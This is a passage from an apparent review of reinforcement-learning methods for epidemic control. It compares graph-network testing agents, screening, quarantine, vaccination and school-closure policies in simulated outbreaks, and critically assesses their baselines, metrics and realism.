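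RLGN's scores only rank people, so the agent uses all its tests every day, even if some are of little value. *Optimizing Resource-Constrained Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Multi-Cluster Outbreak Control Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead presents a method that estimates the value of each test, ranks the tests across many separate clusters of contacts, and leaves part of the testing budget unused if the remaining tests have no positive value.

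### Results on small and large networks

Meirom and colleagues compared RLGN with two groups of methods. The first group consists of four fixed rules. One tests people with the most known infected neighbours, and another tests those with the most contacts. A third uses the numbers from the calculation of λ1, which are higher for people whose contacts are well connected. The fourth estimates each person's risk by assuming that the infection had a single source and only one path to each person. If the last link in that path is between u and v, v's risk after each meeting becomes p·F_u + (1 − p)·F_v, where F_u is u's current risk and F_v is v's risk before the meeting. In the five-person network, Ben's risk after each of four meetings with Ana is 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16. None of the four rules uses negative test results, which is a serious handicap.

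The second group uses supervised learning, in which a neural network learns from examples with known answers. Here the examples are people in simulated outbreaks, and the answer is whether each one is infected that day. The authority then tests the people with the highest predicted risk. The strongest version is the most informative comparison in the paper because it differs from RLGN only in its training objective. It has the same two GNNs and the same inputs, but it is trained to predict who is infected now, while RLGN is trained to reduce infections over the whole run.

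The table gives results for two kinds of network, each with 200 people. A preferential-attachment network grows by adding people who tend to link to those with many contacts already, which produces a few large hubs. The contact-tracing networks are modeled on statistics a government agency collected in April 2020. "Healthy" is the average share of people never infected during a run, and "contained" is the share of runs in which fewer than 60% of people caught the disease.

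| Method | Preferential attachment: healthy | Preferential attachment: contained | Contact tracing: healthy | Contact tracing: contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test people with the most contacts | 30% | 22% | 16% | 0% |
| Supervised learning, no GNN | 13% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Supervised learning with GNNs | 34% | 27% | 32% | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning, no GNN | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% |
| RLGN | 52% | 78% | 40% | 45% |

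Reinforcement learning without a GNN was hardly better than supervised learning without one. Its advantage appeared only when the agent could combine information from across the network. On preferential-attachment networks, the GNNs alone raised the healthy share from 13% to 34%, and training for the long-term result raised it to 52%. Testing the best-connected people reached 30% without using any test results, so this rule could achieve much of what the supervised network did there. The same rule was of little use on the contact-tracing networks.

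Meirom and colleagues also tested how much each part of RLGN contributes. With only one of its two GNNs, the agent's score fell from 0.77 to 0.62. Different selections of position measures changed the results by at most 2%.

The researchers trained RLGN on synthetic networks of 1,000 people, then tested it on preferential-attachment networks of 50,000. It kept 51% of people healthy, almost the same as on small networks, compared with 21% for the supervised model. This is useful because training directly on a network of that size would be slow. However, the large networks came from the same generating procedure as the small ones.

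The researchers found RLGN's clear advantage at R0 values from 2.0 to 2.9 in experiments on preferential-attachment networks, where they varied R0 by changing the average number of contacts. The number of diagnostic tests matters in a similar way, because every method fails when there are too few for the outbreak and every reasonable method succeeds when there are plenty.

### Why finding more infections can lead to a larger outbreak

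The clearest evidence about what RLGN learned comes from networks made up of separate communities. Each community has 30 people, each with about 17 contacts inside it. According to the published settings, a network of two communities has an average of only about two links between them. In a network of three, the communities form a chain, with an average of about one link between neighbouring communities. The outbreak starts in one community, and the agent can test two people a day.

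In the two-community networks, RLGN contained 88% of outbreaks and the best supervised network contained 29%. With three communities, the figures were 53% and 2%; here the researchers counted an outbreak as contained if it reached fewer than 40% of people. Yet the supervised network isolated many more infected people during training. Meirom and colleagues explain that most of those people could do little further harm, while RLGN learned to identify and isolate the few people through whom the infection could reach another community.

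This follows from training the supervised network to predict who is infected. In a community where most people are already infected, a person with ten infected neighbours is almost certainly infected too, so predicting that they are infected improves the training score. Isolating that person may protect nobody, because everyone they meet already has the disease. The person with a contact in the next community may be less likely to be infected, but isolating them can protect 30 people.

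The number of infected people found is also a misleading measure of success. A method that lets the disease reach all three communities has more infected people to find, so its tests come back positive more often. Some of the supervised network's higher count probably comes from its failure to contain the outbreak. The containment figures avoid this problem and show the same advantage for RLGN.

Finding infections is the right goal if the disease doesn't spread while the authority is testing. *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (2026) studies such a task on networks of about 100 people whose infection status stays fixed. The agent tests five people at a time. One method it is compared with picks the people with the most neighbours who have tested positive. That method ignores whom an infected person might infect next, which doesn't matter here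 because nobody else can become infected.

Meirom and colleagues tried to improve the supervised network by giving more weight in training to people with many contacts, but this didn't help. On preferential-attachment networks, it contained 26% of outbreaks with the extra weight and 27% without it. A likely reason is that the weighting affects whose risk the network estimates most accurately, but not what the correct estimate is. Someone with a 30% risk should still get a prediction of 30%, whether they have two contacts or two hundred. The change therefore does not multiply a person's risk by the damage they could do. In the community networks, even that product would have been of limited use if damage were measured by number of contacts, since a person who links two communities has about as many contacts as anyone else.

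None of the fixed rules combined the probability of infection with a measure such as betweenness, which is high for people who link communities. A rule that did would have been a stronger comparison. The community experiment is good evidence that predicting infections is not enough, but it does not show whether a fairly simple rule could have matched the learned policy.

### Testing to isolate and testing to learn

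*Containing a spread through sequential learning* (Chen, Nikpey and colleagues, 2023) takes a step in this direction with a rule developed at about the same time as RLGN. The rule calculates the probability that each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, using both negative and positive tests. It also works backwards in time, because a positive test today means that one of the person's contacts was probably infectious earlier. It then scores each person by the expected number of infections the next day that only they would cause.

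If nobody else can infect their contacts, a person with a 30% chance of being infectious and ten healthy contacts therefore scores higher than one with a 90% chance and one healthy contact. However, the rule looks only one day ahead and counts an infection in an untouched community the same as any other. It does not account for the special danger of a link between communities, which RLGN learned to recognise.

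Chen and colleagues also found a weakness in always testing the people with the highest scores. Once a few people in one part of the network test positive, the people around them have the highest scores, and the authority may keep testing there while an unnoticed outbreak grows elsewhere. For a simplified network, they proved that if the authority starts with wrong beliefs about where the infection is, this rule can do arbitrarily worse than one that adds some random tests. They proposed instead choosing people at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. In their simulations, this helped more when the disease had spread unnoticed for longer, when people's contacts tended to know each other, and when the paths between people were longer.

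Their formula resembles the one RLGN uses to explore different policies, but RLGN stops choosing at random once training ends. Chen and colleagues' method keeps choosing some tests at random during the outbreak, to help the authority find where the infection is. RLGN might learn to test for that purpose without any randomness, since revealing a hidden outbreak leads to fewer infections later and therefore to more reward. The comparisons of healthy and contained shares cannot show whether it did, because they don't separate the benefit of isolating people from the benefit of better information.

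Chen and colleagues point out another difference, which is that RLGN's scores aren't probabilities of infection. A health official could see that RLGN ranks Cara above Ben, but not whether this is because she is more likely to be infected or because she would infect more people.

### How many tests RLGN saves

Meirom and colleagues estimate that the supervised network would need 1.4 to 2 times as many tests to match RLGN. They compared the two on preferential-attachment networks of several sizes. With 300 people, 5% of them infected at the start, and three tests a day, RLGN kept 50% of people healthy and contained 78% of outbreaks. The supervised network kept 27% of people healthy and contained 15% of outbreaks with three tests a day, 41% and 37% with four, and 66% and 76% with six.

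With twice as many tests, the supervised network contained about the same share of outbreaks as RLGN and kept many more people healthy. The results differ on the two measures because a run counts as contained if fewer than 60% of people catch the disease, whether the share is 10% or 59%. RLGN's runs must often have ended only a little below that limit, since half the population was infected on average. If the limit had been 40%, the supervised network with six tests would probably have contained more outbreaks than RLGN.

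RLGN did relatively better when the outbreak was larger at the start. With 10% of the 300 people initially infected, RLGN kept 40% healthy and contained 48% of outbreaks using three tests a day, while the supervised network kept 37% healthy and contained 32% using six. The number of extra tests RLGN is worth therefore depends on the initial size of the outbreak and on which measure the authority cares about.

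The results for larger networks show a similar pattern but are less reliable. The published RLGN figures for 500 people and for 1,000 people are identical, including the margins of error, for all three sizes of initial outbreak. Twelve numbers are very unlikely to match by chance, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

The experiments' testing budget of 1% of the population per day is also generous. In a country of 60 million people, it would mean 600,000 tests a day, with every result available at once. In the two-community networks, the agent could carry out 50 tests over 25 days in a population of 60.

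### How realistic the networks are

The larger experiments used five networks from outside sources, which the table describes. Only one of them comes from measurements of where people were.

| Network | What a link represents | People or accounts | Average links per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-GrQc | Two researchers wrote a paper together | 5,242 | 5.5 |
| Portland | Contact in a population simulated from census data | 10,000 | 39.8 |
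| Email | Messages between email accounts | 32,430 | 3.4 |
| GEMSEC-RO | Friendship on a music service in Romania | 41,773 | 10.7 |
| Montreal | Use of the same WiFi hotspots | 103,425 | 12.2 |

RLGN did better than the alternatives on all five, but how much this mattered in practice varied greatly. On the email network, it contained the outbreak and the supervised network did not. On the co-authorship network, it slowed the outbreak and reduced the number of infections without stopping it. On the music network, there were too few tests for any method to contain the disease. In Portland, RLGN kept 3.7% of people healthy and the supervised network 1.6%, or 370 and 160 people in a population of 10,000. Over 96% caught the disease either way. Each person had about 40 links, so the infection had many other routes and isolating any one person made little difference.

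Co-authors may live on different continents, and friends on a music service may never meet. These networks are better suited to modelling the spread of information or computer viruses, and the researchers also used three of them for their experiments on advertising. Their results show that RLGN has the strength of working on networks with irregular structures that it did not see in training, but they provide little evidence about how a respiratory disease would spread among the same people. Testing epidemic control on such networks is not unusual. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), which tests a very general learning agent on epidemic control, also uses an email network, with 1,133 nodes.

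The contact-tracing experiment is less realistic than it sounds because, for privacy reasons, Meirom and colleagues received only summary statistics, such as how many contacts people had and how likely each contact was to transmit the virus. People had an average of about 1.6 risky contacts a day. They then generated random networks with these properties. Such networks can reproduce the number of contacts per person, but not households, school classes or groups of colleagues who all meet one another, unless those patterns are added separately. This matters particularly for RLGN, because its advantage comes from identifying people who connect otherwise separate groups.

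The timing of contacts is also artificial. Meirom and colleagues turned each fixed network into a temporal one by activating a random selection of links each day. In reality, people see their families every evening and their colleagues on weekdays, and they may cancel other meetings when they feel ill. A policy trained on random days cannot learn from such patterns, and nobody in the simulation changes their behaviour because of the epidemic.

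Perhaps the most favourable assumption is that RLGN receives a complete record of past contacts and the true probability of transmission for each one. The agency that supplied the statistics estimated these probabilities from the length of each contact and the distance between people, so a contact-tracing app could provide something similar for its users. But it would miss everyone without the app, and its estimates could not account for an open window or a mask. Meirom and colleagues suggest that if the probabilities are unknown, the GNN for the spread of the disease can be left out, and the agent would then rely on the other GNN alone.

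They also tested RLGN on a virus more infectious than the one it was trained on. It continued to work well until the average probability of transmission was about 40% higher than in training. This is reassuring about errors in the overall level, but an authority may also be wrong about which contacts are risky, and that error would affect the ranking of people more directly. The paper gives the range of transmission probabilities as 0.5 to 1 in one place and 0.2 to 0.6 in another, so the average could be 0.75 or 0.4. This discrepancy makes the experiment hard to reproduce exactly, because the higher average would make the disease nearly twice as infectious per contact, all else equal.

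Newer work relaxes some of these assumptions but keeps others. *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a synthetic contact network of 202 people in India and ignores differences between contacts by giving every link the same 3% probability of transmission. *Policy-Embedded Graph Expansion* (2026) addresses the missing record of contacts in HIV testing, where the authority discovers the network step by step through referrals. Its method trains a model to generate plausible continuations of the known part of the network, and uses these possible contacts to choose whom to test. On data from real HIV networks, it did better than all the methods it was compared with.

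## Other experiments that act on individuals: screening, tracing and quarantine

Other researchers have trained agents for conditions outside the RLGN experiments: diseases that come back, restrictions imposed without testing, unknown networks, many outbreaks at once and vaccination. Their results show which parts of the problem a learning agent helps with, but not which agent is best, because none of the studies used RLGN as a baseline and each used its own score.

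### Screening for a disease that comes back

Ou and colleagues study diseases such as tuberculosis and influenza with the SIS model, in which a cured person can catch the infection again. In each round, an infected person has a 5% chance of going to a clinic for treatment. Health workers then visit 10% of the population and cure anyone they find infected, a practice called active screening. The agent knows the contact network and who came to the clinic, and aims to maximise the number of healthy people, added up over 100 rounds.

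In the agent's belief state, each person's probability of infection, b, starts at 1/2. If c is the chance that an infected person goes to the clinic, then someone who stays away has a new probability of

b̂ = (1 − c)b / [(1 − b) + (1 − c)b].

With c = 0.05, this lowers 1/2 only to 0.487, so staying away says very little about a person's health. The program then adds the risk from contacts:

b_next = b̂ + (1 − b̂)·[1 − Π(1 − βb̂_u)],

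where the product runs over the person's contacts u, and β is the chance that an infected contact transmits the disease. A visit to the clinic raises the estimated risk of the patient's contacts. A screening doesn't, because the published formula sets the screened person's probability to zero whatever the result. The agent therefore makes less use of positive results than RLGN does.

*Active Screening on Recurrent Diseases Contact Networks with Uncertainty*, an earlier version of this work by Ou, Wang and colleagues, separately estimated the benefit of screening each person and chose the people with the highest estimates. This ignores overlap between the benefits of screening different people, and the later paper reports that the earlier method did not beat REMEDY, an existing planning algorithm.

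The 2021 agent chooses people to screen one at a time. With a budget of k screenings, k "secondary agents" take turns adding a person to the list, each taking the earlier choices into account. They have separate neural networks because the best choice depends on how many screenings remain. A "primary agent" learns the long-term value of a whole list from the number of healthy people after each round. The reward for a single choice is the difference between the list's value with that person and its value without them. If a list has a value of 500 with Cara and 497 without her, the secondary agent that chose her gets a reward of 3.

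Training starts with an easier problem, a method called curriculum learning. A coefficient τ falls gradually from 1 to 0, and the program gives the agent

b̃ = τx + (1 − τ)b and r̃ = τr̄ + (1 − τ)r,

where x is a person's true status, r̄ is the number of infected people on the list and r is the number of healthy people in the whole network. At first, the agent can see every infection and only has to learn to cure infected people. By the end, it has only the estimated probabilities and must consider how its choices affect later infections. On the one network where Ou and colleagues tested this, results were much worse without the curriculum, and also worse with a single agent in place of the secondary agents.

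The table shows how many infections each method prevented compared with no screening by health workers. It counts a person once for every round in which they would have been infected. Fast-REMEDY is a version of REMEDY that ignores the future effects of a screening.

| Network | People | Screen people with most contacts | Screen at random | Fast-REMEDY | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
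| Hospital | 75 | 1,015 | 2,344 | 3,837 | 4,196 |
| Village in India | 202 | 3,115 | 6,388 | 10,033 | 11,270 |
| Exhibition in Dublin | 410 | 4,705 | 8,948 | 9,919 | 13,283 |
| American high school | 788 | 7,725 | 9,636 | 10,298 | 11,743 |
| Online student community | 1,899 | 49,163 | 42,277 | 53,159 | 65,128 |

The paper's claim of an improvement of up to 33% comes from the Dublin network, where the gain over Fast-REMEDY was largest. It means that a third more infections were prevented, not that a third more people were healthy. The difference of 3,364 is about 8% of the total of 41,000 (410 people times 100 rounds).

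The paper's other main claim is that the agent can plan up to ten times further ahead than Full-REMEDY, the version that considers future effects. On the Dublin network, Full-REMEDY could not plan for more than 30 rounds even on a high-performance computer. Over horizons short enough for both methods, the agent did about as well or better. Its main advantage is therefore that it makes long-term planning practical, since training took less than three hours on a laptop for all but the largest network.

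Ou and colleagues also hid up to 80% of the links during training and then tested the agent on the full network. The agent prevented fewer infections when more links had been hidden, but it still did better than the other methods.

### Restricting people without a test

Feng and colleagues' agent can restrict anyone without symptoms, without waiting for a positive test. It can limit people to contacts in their own residential area, forbid contact with strangers or isolate them completely.

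The program first estimates each person's risk from the places they have visited and their contact with infected acquaintances. For each period spent in an area, it multiplies the probability that the person is still healthy by 1 − 0.01·s, where s is the share of visitors known to be infected. For contact with an infected acquaintance, it multiplies that probability by 0.95, so one such contact means a risk of at least 5%. A period in a place where a tenth of the visitors are known to be infected adds only 0.1%.

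This estimate leaves out undiscovered infections, so a GNN adds information about indirect contacts. Its nodes are people and city areas. A table linking 10,000 people to 11 areas has 110,000 entries, while a table linking the people to each other would have 100 million.

The GNN sets three risk thresholds for each person instead of choosing a measure directly, and the measure becomes stricter with each threshold that the person's estimated risk exceeds. This makes learning easier because the agent no longer has to discover that higher risk calls for stricter measures. The thresholds can still differ between people. In one simulation, the agent forbade a person with an estimated risk of 0.4% to meet strangers, but imposed a milder restriction on someone with a risk of 34%. The first person had more contacts and turned out to be infected two days later. Feng and colleagues present this as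 evidence that the agent can find hidden infections, but a single example cannot show how often it needlessly restricts people with low estimated risk.

Over 60 days, 8,289 people caught the disease without intervention and 137 with the new agent. The best entry from the PAPW Challenge, also a reinforcement-learning agent, allowed 187 infections, and its restrictions were about 50% heavier. On the combined score, where lower is better and the minimum is 2, the new agent scored 2.77 and the competition entry 3.22. When intervention began five days after the first known case instead of one, infections rose to 193 for the new agent and 270 for the competition entry.

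Without the GNN, the agent scored 3.42, the same as another competition entry, which predicted who was infected and did not use reinforcement learning. As with RLGN, reinforcement learning had a clear advantage only when combined with a GNN.

### Discovering the network during the outbreak

The agent built by Dong and colleagues starts with a list of 100 people and no information about who meets whom. At each step, it must choose between investigating contacts and quarantining people. Exposed people in this model have no symptoms but can already infect others.

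Symptoms always appear after the same number of days, so when someone falls ill, the program can work out when they caught the disease. It sets their probability of infection to 1 from that day on and recalculates everyone else's risk. It also recalculates risks when new contacts are discovered, since an old infection may have spread along a link that was unknown at the time.

Reinforcement learning trains two neural networks. One decides whether to investigate or quarantine. The other chooses whom to ask, and receives a reward for each new contact it finds, with extra reward for contacts of people known to be infected. The program chooses whom to quarantine without learning, using the rule based on the number of infections expected in the next step.

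The agent did better when it could ask more people at once. With four people per step, it beat methods that had 60% of the links from the start, and with ten, it beat methods that had 80%.

The agent succeeded with 15 per step against methods that had the complete network, but those methods ignore who is likely to be infected, which makes its success less surprising. The quarantine rule also did better than those methods when each was combined with the same two neural networks, so some of the agent's success comes from a formula that involves no learning. To measure how well the agent explores, the researchers would have to compare it with the same formula applied to the complete network.

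### Sharing tests among many clusters

*Optimizing Resource-Constrained Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Multi-Cluster Outbreak Control Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Xueqiao Peng and Andrew Perrault, considers many small outbreaks at once. Each cluster consists of 2 to 40 people exposed to the same infected person. Clusters appear at different times, and up to 40 of them share a daily supply of tests. The tests miss 29% of infections, give a false positive for 1% of healthy people and take a day to process.

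The cost for each cluster, averaged over its members, is

S₁ + α₂S₂ + α₃S₃,

where S₁ is the number of days infectious people spend outside quarantine, S₂ is the number of days healthy people spend in it and S₃ is the number of tests. In the main experiments, α₂ is 0.1 and α₃ is 0.05, so a day of needless quarantine costs a tenth as much as a day at large for an infectious person.

A fixed rule decides who goes into quarantine. If a person is infected with probability q, a day in quarantine has an expected cost of α₂(1 − q), and a day outside it has an expected cost of q. Quarantine is therefore better when

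q > α₂/(1 + α₂).

The threshold is about 9% when α₂ = 0.1. It does not depend on how the authority allocates its tests, so the agent only has to learn whom to test.

Peng and Perrault point out that tests lose their value when the penalty for quarantine, α₂, is very low or very high. Given the error rates above, a positive test raises a contact's risk from 10% to 89%, and a negative one lowers it to 3%. At α₂ = 0.1, this contact would go into quarantine without a test, and a negative result would release them. At α₂ = 0.01, the threshold for quarantine is 1%, so the contact stays in quarantine even after a negative result. At α₂ = 10, the threshold is 91%, so the contact stays free even after a positive result.

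The agent has two levels. At the lower level, a neural network estimates the benefit of testing each person, given a penalty per test. At the upper level, a PPO agent receives only summaries of the clusters and can raise this penalty when the clusters need more tests than are available. Tests then go to the people with the highest estimated benefit, up to the daily limit. The upper level makes one decision a day regardless of population size, and the lower level doesn't need retraining when the supply of tests changes.

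With 20 clusters and 40 tests a day, the average cost was 0.57 with the learned price, 0.65 with a fixed price, and 0.64 with a price that a simple search adjusted each day. The learned price reduced the cost by about 11% compared with the search, and by 5% to 12% across the tighter budgets. Peng and Perrault also report that their agent makes decisions four to eight times faster than the search, but this hardly matters for a daily plan because the search takes less than 20 milliseconds.

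A rule that divided tests equally among clusters and tested people at random had a much higher cost, 1.11, but most of the difference comes from the cost of the tests, because the random rule always uses as many as it can.

| 20 clusters | Infectious days outside quarantine | Days of needless quarantine | Tests per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rule, 40 tests a day | 0.33 | 1.59 | 12.5 |
| Learning agent, 40 tests a day | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.4 |
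| Random rule, 400 tests a day | 0.17 | 1.81 | 36.0 |
| Learning agent, 400 tests a day | 0.30 | 0.99 | 4.1 |

At 40 tests a day, the extra tests account for more than 80% of the difference in cost. At 400 tests a day, the random rule was better at keeping infectious people away from others, but its cost was 2.15, compared with 0.63 for the agent. An authority with plenty of cheap tests might reasonably prefer the random rule.

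The clusters also develop independently, so an infected person in one cannot start an outbreak in another. RLGN's greatest advantage came from isolating people who linked separate communities. These clusters have no such people, so the task is closer to finding infections with few resources.

### Vaccinating people before an outbreak

An authority with a vaccine can protect people who are still healthy. In a star network, vaccinating the hub before the outbreak prevents all transmission between the leaves. A single test of the hub cannot do this, because a negative result changes nothing and a positive result may come when some leaves are already infected. An authority that vaccinates in advance also has no hidden infections to consider, so it can plan from the network and the people most at risk. As Ou and colleagues note, studies of vaccination usually assume permanent immunity and so plan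 a single round of action, whereas screening for a recurrent disease has to continue.

Simulations often represent vaccination by removing a person and all their links, which assumes the vaccine works perfectly. The aim is then to break the network into small pieces. A 2020 study by Wang and colleagues, described in a survey by Liu and colleagues, built a contact network from mobile-device data and used Q-learning to allocate protective resources. Its agent looked for a small group of people whose contacts made up as much of the total as possible.

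Preventing the most infections doesn't always prevent the most deaths, because some well-connected people are young and healthy. *Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning for Minimizing Population Mortality in Epidemic Networks*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, therefore gives each person a risk of dying if infected. (This is a different team from the one that studied unknown networks.) The agent vaccinates one person at a time. After each choice, the program simulates 50 epidemics and rewards the agent for the reduction in expected deaths.

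The researchers trained the agent for about six hours on ten random networks of 50 people, then tested it on 15 artificial networks of 100 to 1,000 people and on four real ones. The real networks link 380 scientists who wrote papers together, 64 weaver birds, 172 voles and 283 tortoises, so none of them records physical contact between people.

When the agent vaccinated 20% of each population, the reported death rate was lower than with three other methods on all 19 networks. The difference was large on a network of 1,000 people with a few big hubs, at 53% compared with 66% for the best alternative. It was small on networks where most people had a similar number of contacts, such as another network of 1,000 where the rates were 75% and 78%.

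These death rates are hard to interpret. In training, each person's risk of dying if infected was chosen at random from 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, an average of 40%. Even if everyone caught the disease, about 40% would die, yet the reported rates go up to 82%. Many are close to 80%, the share of people left unvaccinated. Unless the test networks had much higher risks, the figures may be infection rates instead of death rates, in which case they don't test the study's main idea.

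The death-rate comparison also omits Collective Influence, an established formula for finding important people in a network. The researchers included it when they measured how well each method broke up the real networks, and it sometimes beat the agent. With 20% of the weaver birds removed, the largest group still connected had 10 birds using the formula and 22 using the agent. With 30% removed, the agent did better, with 5 birds compared with 8.

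### How well simple rules do

Rules based only on network position are often easy to beat. In Ou and colleagues' experiments, screening the best-connected people prevented fewer infections than random screening on four of the five networks. That rule screens the same people in every round and never screens anyone else. In Feng and colleagues' city, isolating the 30% of people with the most recent contacts still left 3,557 people infected. Beating such rules is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything complicated.

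Rules that use each person's risk of infection do much better. Feng and colleagues tested one that isolates everyone with an estimated risk above 1%. It allowed 276 infections and scored 3.75, without any learning. Compared with this rule, the agent halved infections and almost halved the burden of restrictions. However, the only other threshold they tried was 1.5%, which did worse in the same scenario, so a threshold below 1% might have come closer to the agent.

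All four agents that face hidden infections rely on an estimate of each person's risk. Ou et al., Feng et al. and Dong et al. calculate it with the simulator's own transmission probabilities, and Peng and Perrault use a neural network trained on simulated outbreaks. Both methods give the agents an accurate model of how the disease spreads. A health authority facing a new virus would not have such a model, so its risk estimates would be less reliable than those in the experiments.

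The largest population in these studies is Feng and colleagues' city of 10,000, while RLGN's largest test had more than 100,000 people. Some methods that make larger populations manageable also simplify the epidemic. Feng and colleagues' GNN represents contacts only through shared places, so it leaves out which people in an area met. Peng and Perrault can rank tests across clusters partly because no infection passes between clusters.

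Feng and colleagues' study is also the only one of the five to test its agent against other teams' competition entries, using a simulator based on the competition's. When the other studies reuse networks, simulators or agents, these mostly come from the same team's earlier work. Ou and colleagues reuse the networks from their 2020 study, Peng and Perrault extend a simulator that Peng and others published in 2023, and the vaccination study uses an earlier agent by some of the same researchers as a baseline.

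## Experiments that set rules for whole populations

Governments usually close schools or limit gatherings for everyone at once. An agent making these decisions has few options at each step and can base its choice on totals, such as the number of people in hospital, so a simple rule may do well. Mai and colleagues cite a 1981 proof by Claude Lefèvre that, in a basic epidemic model, the best level of quarantine or medical care never falls as the number of infectious people rises. When there are only a few levels, any policy with this property is a list of thresholds, such as mild restrictions above 100 cases and a lockdown above 1,000. A learning agent therefore most needs to beat a well-chosen threshold rule, but only one of the four main experiments in this area includes one as a baseline.

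### School closures in British districts

In the simulation of Great Britain by Libin and colleagues, the agent can close a district's schools for a total of two, four or six weeks. Each week it receives the true state of the epidemic and the number of closure weeks left, and it loses reward for each new infection. The disease is pandemic influenza with an R0 of 1.8 or 2.4. People are infectious for 1.8 days on average, so an epidemic in one district is over within 25 weeks.

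Because the epidemic is so short, Libin and colleagues could check the agent against a known optimum. They removed chance from the model of a single district, so that the same closures always led to the same epidemic. A plan is then a list of weeks in which schools close. With at most six closures in 25 weeks, there are about 245,000 lists, few enough for a computer to try them all. The researchers did this for ten districts with different age structures. They then trained PPO on the model with chance included and ran each learned policy 1,000 times. The policies' results matched those of the best list in every district, at both values of R0 and with all three limits on closures.

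Few studies of epidemic control can show that their agent found the best answer. This one could because exhaustive search had already found that answer, which means the problem didn't require a learning agent. The test also provides little evidence on whether reacting to events helps, because the optimum was a fixed schedule for a predictable epidemic.

Exhaustive search becomes impossible when several districts act together. Libin and colleagues chose 11 closely linked districts in Cornwall and Devon, which have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of open and closed schools each week. A single PPO agent received data from all 11 and decided which districts should close their schools. The researchers compared this joint policy with 11 separately trained policies run together, while schools in the other 368 districts stayed open. The joint policy prevented more infections at both values of R0. Its advantage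 was larger at an R0 of 1.8, possibly because a slower epidemic leaves more time to coordinate. The agent was still improving at that value when training ended after 100,000 simulated epidemics.

Coordination may not explain the whole advantage. The researchers trained the separate policies the same way as in the single-district experiment, so the training probably never included infections arriving from neighboring districts. Separate agents trained inside the national model would have been a fairer comparison. Libin and colleagues also did not test a threshold rule, such as closing a district's schools once 1% of its residents are infectious.

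### PandemicSimulator

Kompella and colleagues call their program PandemicSimulator. Its standard town has 1,000 people, 300 homes, five offices, one school, four grocery stores, four other shops, four hair salons and a hospital that can treat ten critical patients. Children attend school for eight hours on weekdays, adults go to an assigned workplace, and everyone except children has a favourite shop and hair salon. Some people are at higher risk of severe illness. In any hour, each person has a 1% chance of ignoring the rules.

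Each type of place has separate contact rates between workers, between visitors, and between workers and visitors. In a grocery store, for example, a customer has a 30% chance of contact with each of the other customers there that hour. The risks from several contacts combine as in the five-person network. The chance of transmission per contact varies between infectious people and averages 3%, so ten contacts with infectious people lead to infection about 26% of the time.

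Each day, the program tests 2% of people without symptoms, 30% of those with symptoms and all critical patients. The tests miss 1% of infections and give a false positive for 0.1% of healthy people. Most of the agent's uncertainty therefore comes from untested people, and the reported numbers are late and too low.

The agent doesn't decide whom to test. It controls a single scale of restrictions with five stages.

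| Stage | Personal rules | Cut in contact rates | Largest gathering (people at high risk) | Closed | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No limit | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 | Stay home if sick; better hygiene | None | 50 (25) | Nothing | 0.013 |
| 2 | As in stage 1, plus masks | 30% | 25 (10) | Schools, hair salons | 0.035 |
| 3 | As in stage 2 | 50% | None allowed | Schools, hair salons | 0.065 |
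| 4 | As in stage 2 | 70% | None allowed | Schools, hair salons, offices, shops other than grocery stores | 0.1 |

Every day, the agent can move up one stage, move down one stage or stay where it is. The daily cost in the table comes from the reward,

r = −0.4·max((n − 10)/10, 0) − 0.1·(stage/4)^1.5,

where n is the number of people in critical condition. The program subtracts a further 0.02 for each stage by which the restrictions change. A day at stage 4 costs as much as having 12.5 critical patients in a hospital with room for ten. Infections and deaths cost nothing directly as long as the hospital has room, an omission that matters in later experiments with incomplete goals.

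Kompella and colleagues trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards a policy both for performing well and for keeping some randomness in its choices. Training took about four hours and a million simulated days, in runs of 120 days. They compared the trained policy with three fixed schedules. Each goes directly to stage 4 when ten people are infected and stays there for 30 days. One then lifts all restrictions at once, another steps down through the stages every five days, and the third does so every ten days. The researchers also tested rough imitations of the early Swedish and Italian responses.

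Without restrictions, everyone in the town caught the disease, and infections peaked around day 25. Among the fixed schedules, the slowest reopening led to the fewest deaths. A second wave followed after all restrictions ended, but the hospital did not overflow. Over 30 simulated outbreaks, the learned policy did better than the slowest schedule on every measure the researchers compared, including the peak in critical cases and the cost of restrictions. It tended to stay at stage 2, with schools closed, until the second wave was under control.

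The policy also worked in a town of 10,000 people without further training. Around day 40, however, it switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4, which would be hard to follow in a real town. Allowing a change only every three days reduced the switching with little loss of reward, and allowing one only every week lowered the reward slightly more.

The fixed schedules respond to the outbreak only when they begin, then follow the calendar even if the hospital is filling up or the disease has disappeared. The learned policy can respond every day, so its success shows that feedback is useful, but not that the feedback rule has to be learned. A rule that tightens restrictions by one stage when the hospital has more than six critical patients, and loosens them when it has fewer than three, would use some of the same information. Kompella and colleagues cite research on such "trigger" rules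 but did not test one against their agent. They suggest translating learned policies into simpler rules that officials could apply.

In the team's other experiments, the town's weekday contact network split into many more separate groups at stage 4 than at any other stage, while the networks at the lower stages differed little from one another. Closing offices therefore probably matters more than the gradual scale of stages suggests. The team also tested contact tracing going back two, five or ten days. It helped most when the government tested many people, because each new case then led to more contacts who could stay at home. Testing everyone daily often ended the outbreak, but missed infections sometimes let it continue slowly.

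The town is only loosely based on data. The researchers describe the contact rates and most of the testing rates as their best guesses. They set the average chance of transmission by matching the time to the peak in Swedish deaths, about 30 days. They tried values from 1% to 3% and chose 3%, the top of the range, so a higher value might have matched better.

### Combining masks, vaccines and closures

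Mai and colleagues let the agent set each measure separately, at any level from zero to full strength, whereas a single scale of restrictions makes it adopt all the measures in a stage together. They presented their benchmark at the 2023 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Three of its six environments offer masks and vaccination, and the other three add school and workplace closures. Each set of measures appears with three disease models: a basic model with susceptible, infectious and recovered people (SIR), one with two vaccine doses and reinfection (SIRV), and one with 15 groups that also covers hospital care and quarantine (C15).

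The reward is the negative of the total cost in dollars. Masks cost 5 cents per person per day, a vaccination costs $40, and closing a school or workplace costs $1.80 per affected person per day. Each infectious person costs $173 a day, as much as a day's masks for 3,460 people, and each death costs $100,000.

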